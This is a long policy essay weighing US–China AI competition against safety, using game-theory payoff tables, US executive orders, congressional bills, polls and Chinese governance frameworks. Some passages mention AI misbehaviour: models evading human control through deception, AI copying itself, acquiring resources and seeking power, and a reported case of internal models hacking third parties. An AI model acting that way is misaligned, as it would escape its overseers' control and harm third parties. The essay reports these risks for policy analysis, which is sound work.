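# Would the United States and China put AI safety ahead of their competition for power?

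## The question and the argument behind it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and compete over it as a source of economic and military strength. Their governments also talk about keeping it safe. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three days later, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations for AI, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

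A common argument holds that safety will lose. AI safety means measures that lower the chance of serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of control, the last being the case where systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. The argument has four premises:

1. Each state wants the lead in AI more than it fears an AI disaster.
2. Safety costs capability.
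3. So each state does best by cutting safety, whatever the other does.
4. No agreement can change this, because neither state could check that the other was keeping its promise.

If all four are true, neither government will put safety first, however sincerely its leaders speak of guardrails.

### What the premises claim

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China in second place in AI, "trailing substantially", and said that the United States wants to keep it that way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Clips of both remarks open a Brookings podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), whose two guests then reject the idea of a race as an oversimplification. The remarks show that officials value the lead, but not how large a risk of disaster they would run to keep it, and the first premise depends on how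 they weigh the two.

The claim that safety reduces capability refers to a safety tax, which is the capability, time or money that a developer or state gives up to make AI safer. If a company spends two months testing a model for dangerous behaviour, it releases the model two months later and cannot use the chips running the tests to train the next one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states that artificial general intelligence (AI that handles most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety than to build safely. It adds that a race would leave less time for safety research and draw resources away from it.

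A state has reason to cut safety "whatever the other does" because doing so gives it the lead over a careful rival and keeps it from falling behind a careless one. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, and a state that has one does not need to guess what its rival will do.

The fourth premise is that a treaty would not get the two states out of this result, even if both disliked it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder for inspectors to count than missiles and aircraft. Present methods of measuring what it can do are also imprecise and often wrong. Governments might refuse as much monitoring as a serious agreement would need. In the long run, better algorithms may let developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) on widely available hardware, which would leave little for inspectors to check.

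The step from the first two premises to the third is weaker than it looks. A government that "wants the lead more than it fears a disaster" might prefer a risky victory to a safe draw, or it might only prefer a risky draw to a safe defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who describe officials who would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. Such officials could still like a safe draw best.

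### The same two states in two games

Suppose each state can either keep its safety measures or cut them. If both keep them, each scores 3. A state that cuts them loses 2 points for the added chance of disaster. A state also gains 3 points if it pulls ahead of its rival and loses 3 if it falls behind. The numbers are invented. Each cell gives the American score first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China keeps safety | China cuts safety |
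|---|---|---|
| United States keeps safety | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States cuts safety | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps its safety measures, the United States gets 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If China cuts, the United States gets 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. Cutting is better for the United States either way, and the same reasoning holds for China. Both therefore cut and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept their safety measures. The pessimistic argument describes this game, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

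In another version of the example, pulling ahead adds 1 point instead of 3, perhaps because the government doubts that it could turn a few months' lead into lasting power. Everything else, including the harm from falling behind, stays the same.

| Trust dilemma | China keeps safety | China cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps safety | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States cuts safety | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

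The United States now does better by being careful if China is careful (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but it still does better by cutting corners if China cuts them (1 rather than 0). Since neither choice is always better, both states can end up being careful or both can end up cutting corners, depending on what each expects the other to do. Scholars call this a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or an assurance game.

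Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China keeping its safety measures. If the United States keeps its own, it scores 3*p* on average. If it cuts them, it scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so the United States should keep its measures if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to do the same. If falling behind meant losing 6 points instead of 3, *p* would have to be at least four fifths. Two governments that both prefer restraint can therefore be very hard to reassure, because each has so much to lose by trusting wrongly.

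The danger of cutting safety measures is 2 points in both tables. The prisoner's dilemma requires both the gain from leading and the loss from trailing to exceed that danger, while the trust dilemma requires only the loss from trailing to exceed it. (If the danger exceeded both, each state would keep its safety measures whatever the other did.) The officials whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind fit the trust dilemma as well as the prisoner's dilemma, so their fear of lagging behind does not establish the third premise.

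Small steps and inspections also have different effects in the two games. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the two sides might start with something easy, such as farm trade, partly to build trust. That is sensible in a trust dilemma, where anything that raises *p* helps. In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust only makes the other side easier to cheat, and inspections help only if discovery brings a penalty. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating in time cuts its own safety too, leaving the cheat with 1 instead of 4. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, the pessimist still has to show that inspections would fail.

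### The security dilemma

Neither government can see the other's scores, so each has to infer them from behaviour, and protective behaviour is easy to misread. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less secure and provoke a response. Two states that would both have accepted restraint can therefore abandon it out of fear of each other.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By that reasoning, American chip rules are defensive. For China, though, a rule that limits what its companies can train has the same effect whether the American motive is defence or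 dominance.

China is already responding to the controls. Bessent himself remarked that it was ordering few H200s, the most advanced AI chips that Chinese buyers can get under licence from the American company Nvidia, while it tried to build its own range of chips. Kyle Chan, a guest on the Brookings podcast, thinks the controls slow Chinese laboratories for now but also push Chinese policymakers towards supplying their own chips. With its own chips, China would be harder to slow, which would give Washington more to worry about. Rendall and colleagues fear the same spiral on a larger scale. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

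### What would count as putting safety first

A government prioritises safety when it accepts a real loss of speed, market or military advantage for safety's sake. A loss accepted for another reason does not count. The American ban on selling the most advanced chips to China costs American companies sales, but the government hopes to gain a lead from it. Licensing sales of the H200 chip to China gives up a little of that lead for commercial gain. Rendall and colleagues take the looser rules on the H200 as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. That seems fair, but a government that slows its own race for the sake of trade is not putting safety first by doing so.

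A state that hurries now so that it can be careful later is harder to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead on safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. This plan would count as prioritising safety only once the state gave up some of its lead to do that work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

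Statements are poor evidence of whether a government would put safety first, because a government that doesn't care about safety can make the same statements as one that does. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is an example, at least so far. By Bessent's account, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". A promise that doesn't affect the competition requires little sacrifice, so the presidents could have made it whether or not they meant it.

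Public dismissals of AI safety are just as weak as evidence of what a government will do. In September 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the two governments discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

A costly signal is an act that shows a government's priorities because a government with other priorities would not make the sacrifice it requires. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government determined to keep every technical advantage would have kept this information secret. But the United States gave up little by sharing it, since Americans were also safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile without orders. The decision to share is therefore good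 evidence that Washington wanted to prevent an accident, but no evidence that it wanted to stop competing.

### What "safety" means in the two capitals

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the Chinese embassy's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi calls for joint work to prevent "AI security risks". The original almost certainly uses *anquan*, so "AI safety risks" would be an equally good translation. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern a model that escapes human control, but it may also concern stolen data, dependence on foreign chips or political speech that the Communist Party does not want.

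*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and quotes Vice President JD Vance: "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 Trump was endorsing safety regulations on television, though on the same trip he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The vocabulary is a bad guide to policy in either country, so it helps more to ask what harm a measure would prevent and whether the rival would welcome it.

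National security in the ordinary sense mostly doesn't give the two countries common ground, because the chip rules protect the United States by holding China back. Control of political content is no better. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two countries' content-moderation standards diverging along with their social and political priorities. A Chinese rule that keeps chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects may take developers considerable effort to follow, but it is not AI safety in the sense defined above, and Americans gain nothing from it.

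Misuse is partly a shared problem. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, lists the spread of capable models, cyberattacks and misuse by non-state actors among both governments' worries. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account that Stan relayed in *Always under human control* (2026). The shared interest does not extend to the two governments' own operations. Both would call it misuse if a criminal gang used AI to attack a power grid, but if one of the governments ordered the attack, only the victim would call it that.

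The United States and China can have similar worries about accidents, where a system fails at the job it was built for, without sharing an interest in preventing them. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Unreliable systems were among the common concerns. They collected the documents in April 2024, and their American material relied heavily on an executive order by President Joe Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Even with this overlap, each government can worry about its own unreliable systems and care very little about the other's. A driverless car that crashes in Wuhan does not hurt anyone in Ohio, but a military warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack threatens both countries. The Shenzhen understanding addresses this narrower class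 of accident.

The two countries' common interest is strongest in preventing loss of control. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, because the harm would cross borders. But a government will act on this interest only if it believes in the danger, and they expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction unless there is concrete evidence. There are signs that the two governments don't dismiss it entirely. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two sides had narrowed their AI agenda to three risks, with unexpected failures or loss of control listed first.

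Even a disaster that both sides dread does not by itself make either hold back. Suppose, in the first table, that each state loses a further 2 points whenever the other cuts safety. If both cut, each now ends at −1, and a careful state facing a careless rival ends at −2. Cutting is still better by one point, as before, because the extra harm depends on the rival's choice and not on the state's own. But the other's caution is now worth 5 points to each state, up from 3. This gives even a government that has no intention of slowing down a reason to give its safety methods to a rival, as the Americans did with their nuclear locks.

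## What the United States government has said

A series of presidential documents, most of them executive orders, is the fullest record of how US officials weigh the lead in AI against the danger of an AI disaster. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The next president can cancel it with a signature, and it can impose duties on private companies only where a law passed by Congress allows it. These documents are somewhat better evidence than speeches because they give named officials tasks and deadlines, but a president can still sign one without giving anything up.

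### Biden: safety as part of leading

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and the second is that innovation would allow the country to lead. In the eighth, Biden wrote that American leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it also meant building safeguards and promoting them abroad, including among competitors.

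The order's strictest section relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could do tasks that pose a serious risk to security. He gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first two are forms of misuse, and the last is loss of control. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the rule covered models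 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The government would have learned a great deal from these reports, but the order gave it no power to stop a model. A company that found its model could deceive its overseers had to report the result and any remedy it had tried, but could still release the model. Biden also wrote that he wanted to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits", but did not say how much reduction would be undue.

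A year later Biden linked safety and leadership more closely in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden warned that a slow government risked losing ground to "strategic competitors", and that giving up the American lead would make AI less safe worldwide. He also argued that building the means to test AI would be "essential" to preserving that lead, because the United States had often led both in new technologies and in the tests and standards that made them reliable.

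The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department 180 days to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time). The testers were to check whether the models could assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to build classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department had the same time to build them for nuclear and radiological threats.

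A doctrine that safety and leadership always support each other gives little guidance when they conflict. Suppose a Chinese laboratory had been three months from matching an American model, and the institute had found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The institute would have told the developer and recommended changes. The developer would then have had to decide whether to give up some of its three-month lead to make them. Biden's documents list safety first, but they do not show how much of the lead he would have given up for it.

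### Trump and the race for dominance

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within days he signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which directed his staff to write an AI action plan. According to the plan's introduction, the aim was to retain American dominance in a global race.

In January 2025 Trump showed some awareness of loss of control when he spoke of AI as possibly becoming "the rabbit that gets away". In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) take this remark as a sign that he saw the danger. They also cite the policy scholar Dean Ball's argument that Republicans might address catastrophic risks in a more focused way than Democrats, because the Biden administration had bundled AI policy with a broad range of social issues. That was a reasonable hope in April 2025,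 but one remark is thin support for it, and the plan that followed in July had a different emphasis.

The cover of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has the words "Winning the Race" above a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the White House compared the contest to the space race and called Biden's AI policies "dangerous". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the introduction in its annotated edition, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

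The plan first recommends deregulation. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that needlessly hindered AI, and to consider withholding AI-related funds from states with burdensome laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to review investigations begun under Biden. The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it let developers decide whether to release their models openly.

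The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, also contains a good deal about safety. The White House acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. It recommended a research programme, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. It justified the programme on military grounds, arguing that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence, "where lives are at stake", and that better understanding would let the United States use AI more fully.

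The plan also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test their frontier models for usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The center was also to check foreign models for back doors and other malicious behaviour. The White House reasoned that because America led in AI, the dangers in American models probably indicated what its adversaries would soon have.

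The firmest safety measure was in biosecurity. The White House recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both orders and customers. It wanted to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's memorandum had also asked for work on DNA screening and for tests of biological, cyber and nuclear dangers, so this part of American policy changed less between presidents than the rhetoric would suggest.

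Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan and counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. Calling that investment central is generous, since the plan begins with cutting red tape. The safety provisions are substantial, but hardly any of them would delay an American developer. Interpretability research may even speed up the use of AI, and DNA screening falls on laboratories and their suppliers. The reports that Biden required did burden developers slightly, and the plan did not replace them. The plan also did not name loss of control as a danger, although the research on control would be relevant to it.

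Leading meant spreading American AI abroad as well as having the best model. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order of the same month, Trump wrote that the world should adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. This kind of lead leaves more room for caution than a lead in capability, which shrinks whenever a company stops to test. Foreign buyers may prefer a product they trust, and Brundage and Werner argue that clear American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive.

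### The order that Trump postponed

In this record, Trump visibly had to choose between more government testing and a smaller burden on developers only once. His administration had drafted an order on frontier models and cybersecurity, which he was due to sign on May 21, 2026. He called off the signing because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He disliked "certain aspects" of the text and reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

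Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30. Trump gave up as much as 60 days of testing to protect the US lead, but he kept more than twice the 14 days that some industry officials had wanted.

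Trump opens the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* by writing that the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security concerns. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access. A clause at the end of the section on these models rules out using it to require licences or permits.

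The order is narrower than Biden's because the test measures only cyber capability. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens or deceiving the people supervising it. The order mainly addresses misuse. It is also somewhat relevant to loss of control, since a model that is good at hacking could more easily break out of the computers meant to contain it, but Trump did not give that as a reason.

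Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, described the order as a sharp change in policy. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) was more specific, noting that Trump's earlier orders had largely concerned deregulation and state laws, and that this was the first to give federal agencies a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced systems. The administration itself stressed continuity, and its stated goal did not change. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the order alongside the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and said that the United States should continue "to dominate globally".

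By September the government appeared to be doing more than the order had promised. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes a secret system of "de facto licensing" under which officials had restricted the release of several American models. The administration had not published the framework, and others had gone to court to obtain it. Trump was saying that month that he wanted no new rules. If the paper's description is right, his officials went further than his public refusal to license AI models suggested.

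### September 2026

That month, several heads of American AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He was replying to Secretary-General António Guterres, who had asked for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards less than an hour earlier. A new UN science report that supported Guterres's request described a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump said that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone had also predicted death from global warming within 12 years.

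*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reports milder remarks. Trump said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, but that the United States would lead safely and responsibly and would watch AI closely through the Justice Department. Two days later, shortly before Xi Jinping arrived at the White House for talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Roytburg contrasts this with Bessent's proposal, made that same week, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

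The June order gives some idea of what a Justice Department guardrail would be. In it, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prison may deter a criminal gang, but it does much less to prevent accidents and loss of control, because the system's makers may not have intended any harm and prosecution comes only after the damage is done.

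Bessent and Trump both rejected a slowdown, but for different reasons. Bessent objected that China would not stop. That objection would no longer hold if China agreed to stop and the United States could verify it. The Center for American Progress saw the same possibility in his remark, though it allowed that nothing might change. Trump argued at the UN that the danger was exaggerated and the growth too valuable to hold back, and a Chinese promise to stop would not address either point.

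On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Technology executives signed a separate accord alongside the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under the new name, an American promise about "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot.

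Trump changed his tone again in November, when he said on television, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that he supported safety regulations. By early December he had not followed this with an order that would slow or stop a frontier model.

### Congress and the states

Some members of Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

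| Proposal | What the government could block | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models found to be dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Developers need permission first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a set speed | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

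The MONITOR Act would reverse the position Trump took in June, when he ruled out reading his order as a licensing scheme. The SAFE AI draft would let the government limit how fast American AI improves even if China set no such limit, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any of the three would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. They show that an American government could give itself the power to put safety first, and that some legislators want it to, but they are not yet United States policy.

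States have moved faster than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that California and New York had passed a series of laws on frontier models. The best known are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits of frontier models, starting in January 2028. Several leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them without federal action. But publishing a safety plan is a much lighter requirement than getting permission before releasing a model.

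The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI regulations that also set up a Justice Department task force to fight them in court. The department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law. That law is about discrimination by algorithms, so the department's involvement shows opposition to state regulation more than to AI safety. The Action Plan had allowed for "prudent" state laws that were not "unduly restrictive to innovation". Biden also used the word "unduly" when expressing concern that safety rules might take away too many of AI's benefits. Neither president specified how much restriction would be too much.

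### Whether voters give a president a reason for caution

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one of the five, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

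Judging by these numbers, a president could slow AI down without offending most voters in either party, which is unusual in American politics. It is less clear that a president who refuses to slow down would lose votes. People can hold an opinion without voting on it, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" may think about AI only a few times a year. The questions also don't mention China. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to a slowdown that lets China pass the United States, and a rival candidate would raise that possibility.

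Technology leaders, by contrast, have strong views and direct access to the president. If the reports about May are correct, a few phone calls helped to postpone an order that most of the public would probably have welcomed. Trump cannot run for a third term, so voters now influence him mainly through his party's worries about its elections. The public would accept a president's caution on AI, and might modestly reward it, but public pressure is not yet strong enough to force a president to be cautious.

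### The first premise, applied to Washington

Presidents Biden and Trump both set out to keep the United States ahead in AI, and both ordered or recommended tests for cyber and biological dangers. Biden included safeguards in his definition of leadership, so an American company that got ahead with an unsafe model would have failed by his standard. Trump measures success by dominance, and welcomes safety work as long as it does not delay developers for long.

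Bessent's remark about a pause suggests that the government would accept some danger from AI to stay level with China rather than fall behind safely. He feared stopping alone, and he did not say that he would refuse to stop if China did too. Trump's language of "unchallenged" dominance suggests that the government would also accept danger to get ahead of China, even if it could stay level safely. But his clearest choice was between 90 days of testing and 30. It shows that he would trade some safety for speed, and it is poor evidence of what he would do about a danger that he took seriously.

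How seriously he takes the danger could matter as much as how badly he wants to win. Suppose one government in the earlier trust dilemma, where pulling ahead is worth 1 point, counts the danger of cutting safety as a loss of half a point instead of 2. If its rival keeps safety, it expects 3.5 points from cutting safety and 3 from keeping it. If its rival cuts safety, it expects 2.5 from cutting and 0 from keeping. Cutting looks better either way, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the government doesn't want power any more than before.

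The administration could change its mind if the danger from AI became harder to doubt. This seems to have happened with cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration was "mugged by reality" into restricting models despite its dislike of regulation. The risk of losing control of AI has not yet changed what the president says in public. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. Two months later, Trump compared people who warn of an AI disaster to climate alarmists in a speech at the UN.

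## What the Chinese government has said

Chinese officials have stated their views on AI in development plans, regulations, technical frameworks, diplomatic proposals and Communist Party essays. Nearly all of these texts treat leadership and safety as goals that go together, much as Biden's did. But the texts differ greatly in authority, so the significance of a strong warning about AI depends on who had to act on it.

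### Who has to act on a Chinese text

The Communist Party directs the Chinese state. Xi Jinping's statements to the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, outrank any ministry's document, but they are not law. Ministries have to turn them into plans and rules before companies have to change what they do.

Officials read *Qiushi*, which Trivium China (2026) describes as the Party's top theory journal, to learn which ideas the leadership finds acceptable. It publishes Xi's speeches and ministers' articles, but also essays by writers who list no official position, and those essays are not binding on anyone. Commentary on the journal's website has even less authority.

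A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, sets goals for ministries and provinces, and officials' careers can depend on meeting them. When a regulator issues "measures", companies must obey them or may have to suspend their services. Technical committees publish frameworks, which advise companies and the people who write standards. The law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television in September 2026 that the newest safety framework was not mandatory but that regulators could judge companies against it, according to Huaqiao's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026).

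| Text | Who issued it | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* essay on AI governance (2026) | The Party's theory journal | Nobody |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) and Action Plan (2025) | China's leaders, as proposals to other countries | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | A standards committee under the internet regulator | Nobody directly, though standards writers draw on it |
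| AI development plan (2017) and AI Plus (2025) | State Council | Ministries and provinces |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | National People's Congress | Ministries and provinces |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | The internet regulator, jointly with other agencies | Developers, with less legal force than measures |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | The internet regulator and six other agencies | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China |

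### The plans to lead

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens with the aim of building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI. According to China Justice Observer's summary (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. The State Council also wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the industry's worth at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. If the two figures count the same companies, China met that target five years early.

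In 2017, the State Council also wanted China to be able to assess and control AI's dangers by 2025. It told officials to keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase Chinese leaders still use, but it did not tell them what to do if a safety measure put the 2030 goal at risk.

Xi again called for both catching up in AI and controlling its risks in April 2025, at a Politburo study session, where members hear a lecture from an expert and Xi then gives his view. He told them to acknowledge the gap between China and the leaders in AI, and to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to deal with them.

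That August the State Council launched AI Plus, a policy to spread AI throughout the economy. Its targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar products were more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Party's Central Committee then recommended that the next five-year plan aim for the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial use. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, described how AI Plus would continue under that plan. Officials would start with dangerous and exhausting work such as mining and disaster relief, and build trial centres for manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine (Han Zhongnan, 2026, *Improving the "AI Plus" Policy System*).

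The five-year plan also provides for lighter regulation. Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) quotes a passage in favour of "sandbox supervision", which lets companies test new products under a regulator's oversight and make some mistakes without punishment. A provincial official working from these plans would have numerical targets for adopting AI and none for making it safer, and so would be likely to put adoption ahead of safety when time or money is short.

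### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The most detailed official Chinese writing on AI safety comes from National Technical Committee 260, a standards body under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024, already covered loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this first version to a declaration of goals and principles.

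A year later the committee published a revision, Framework 2.0. It now thought control might be lost if AI made a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then began acquiring resources and copying itself. It added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages and for developers to build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee did not explain how either measure would stop a system that could copy itself elsewhere.

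Framework 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The committee warned that a flaw in a widely used model could spread to every product that other companies build from it, and that criminals could retrain an open model for malicious purposes. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

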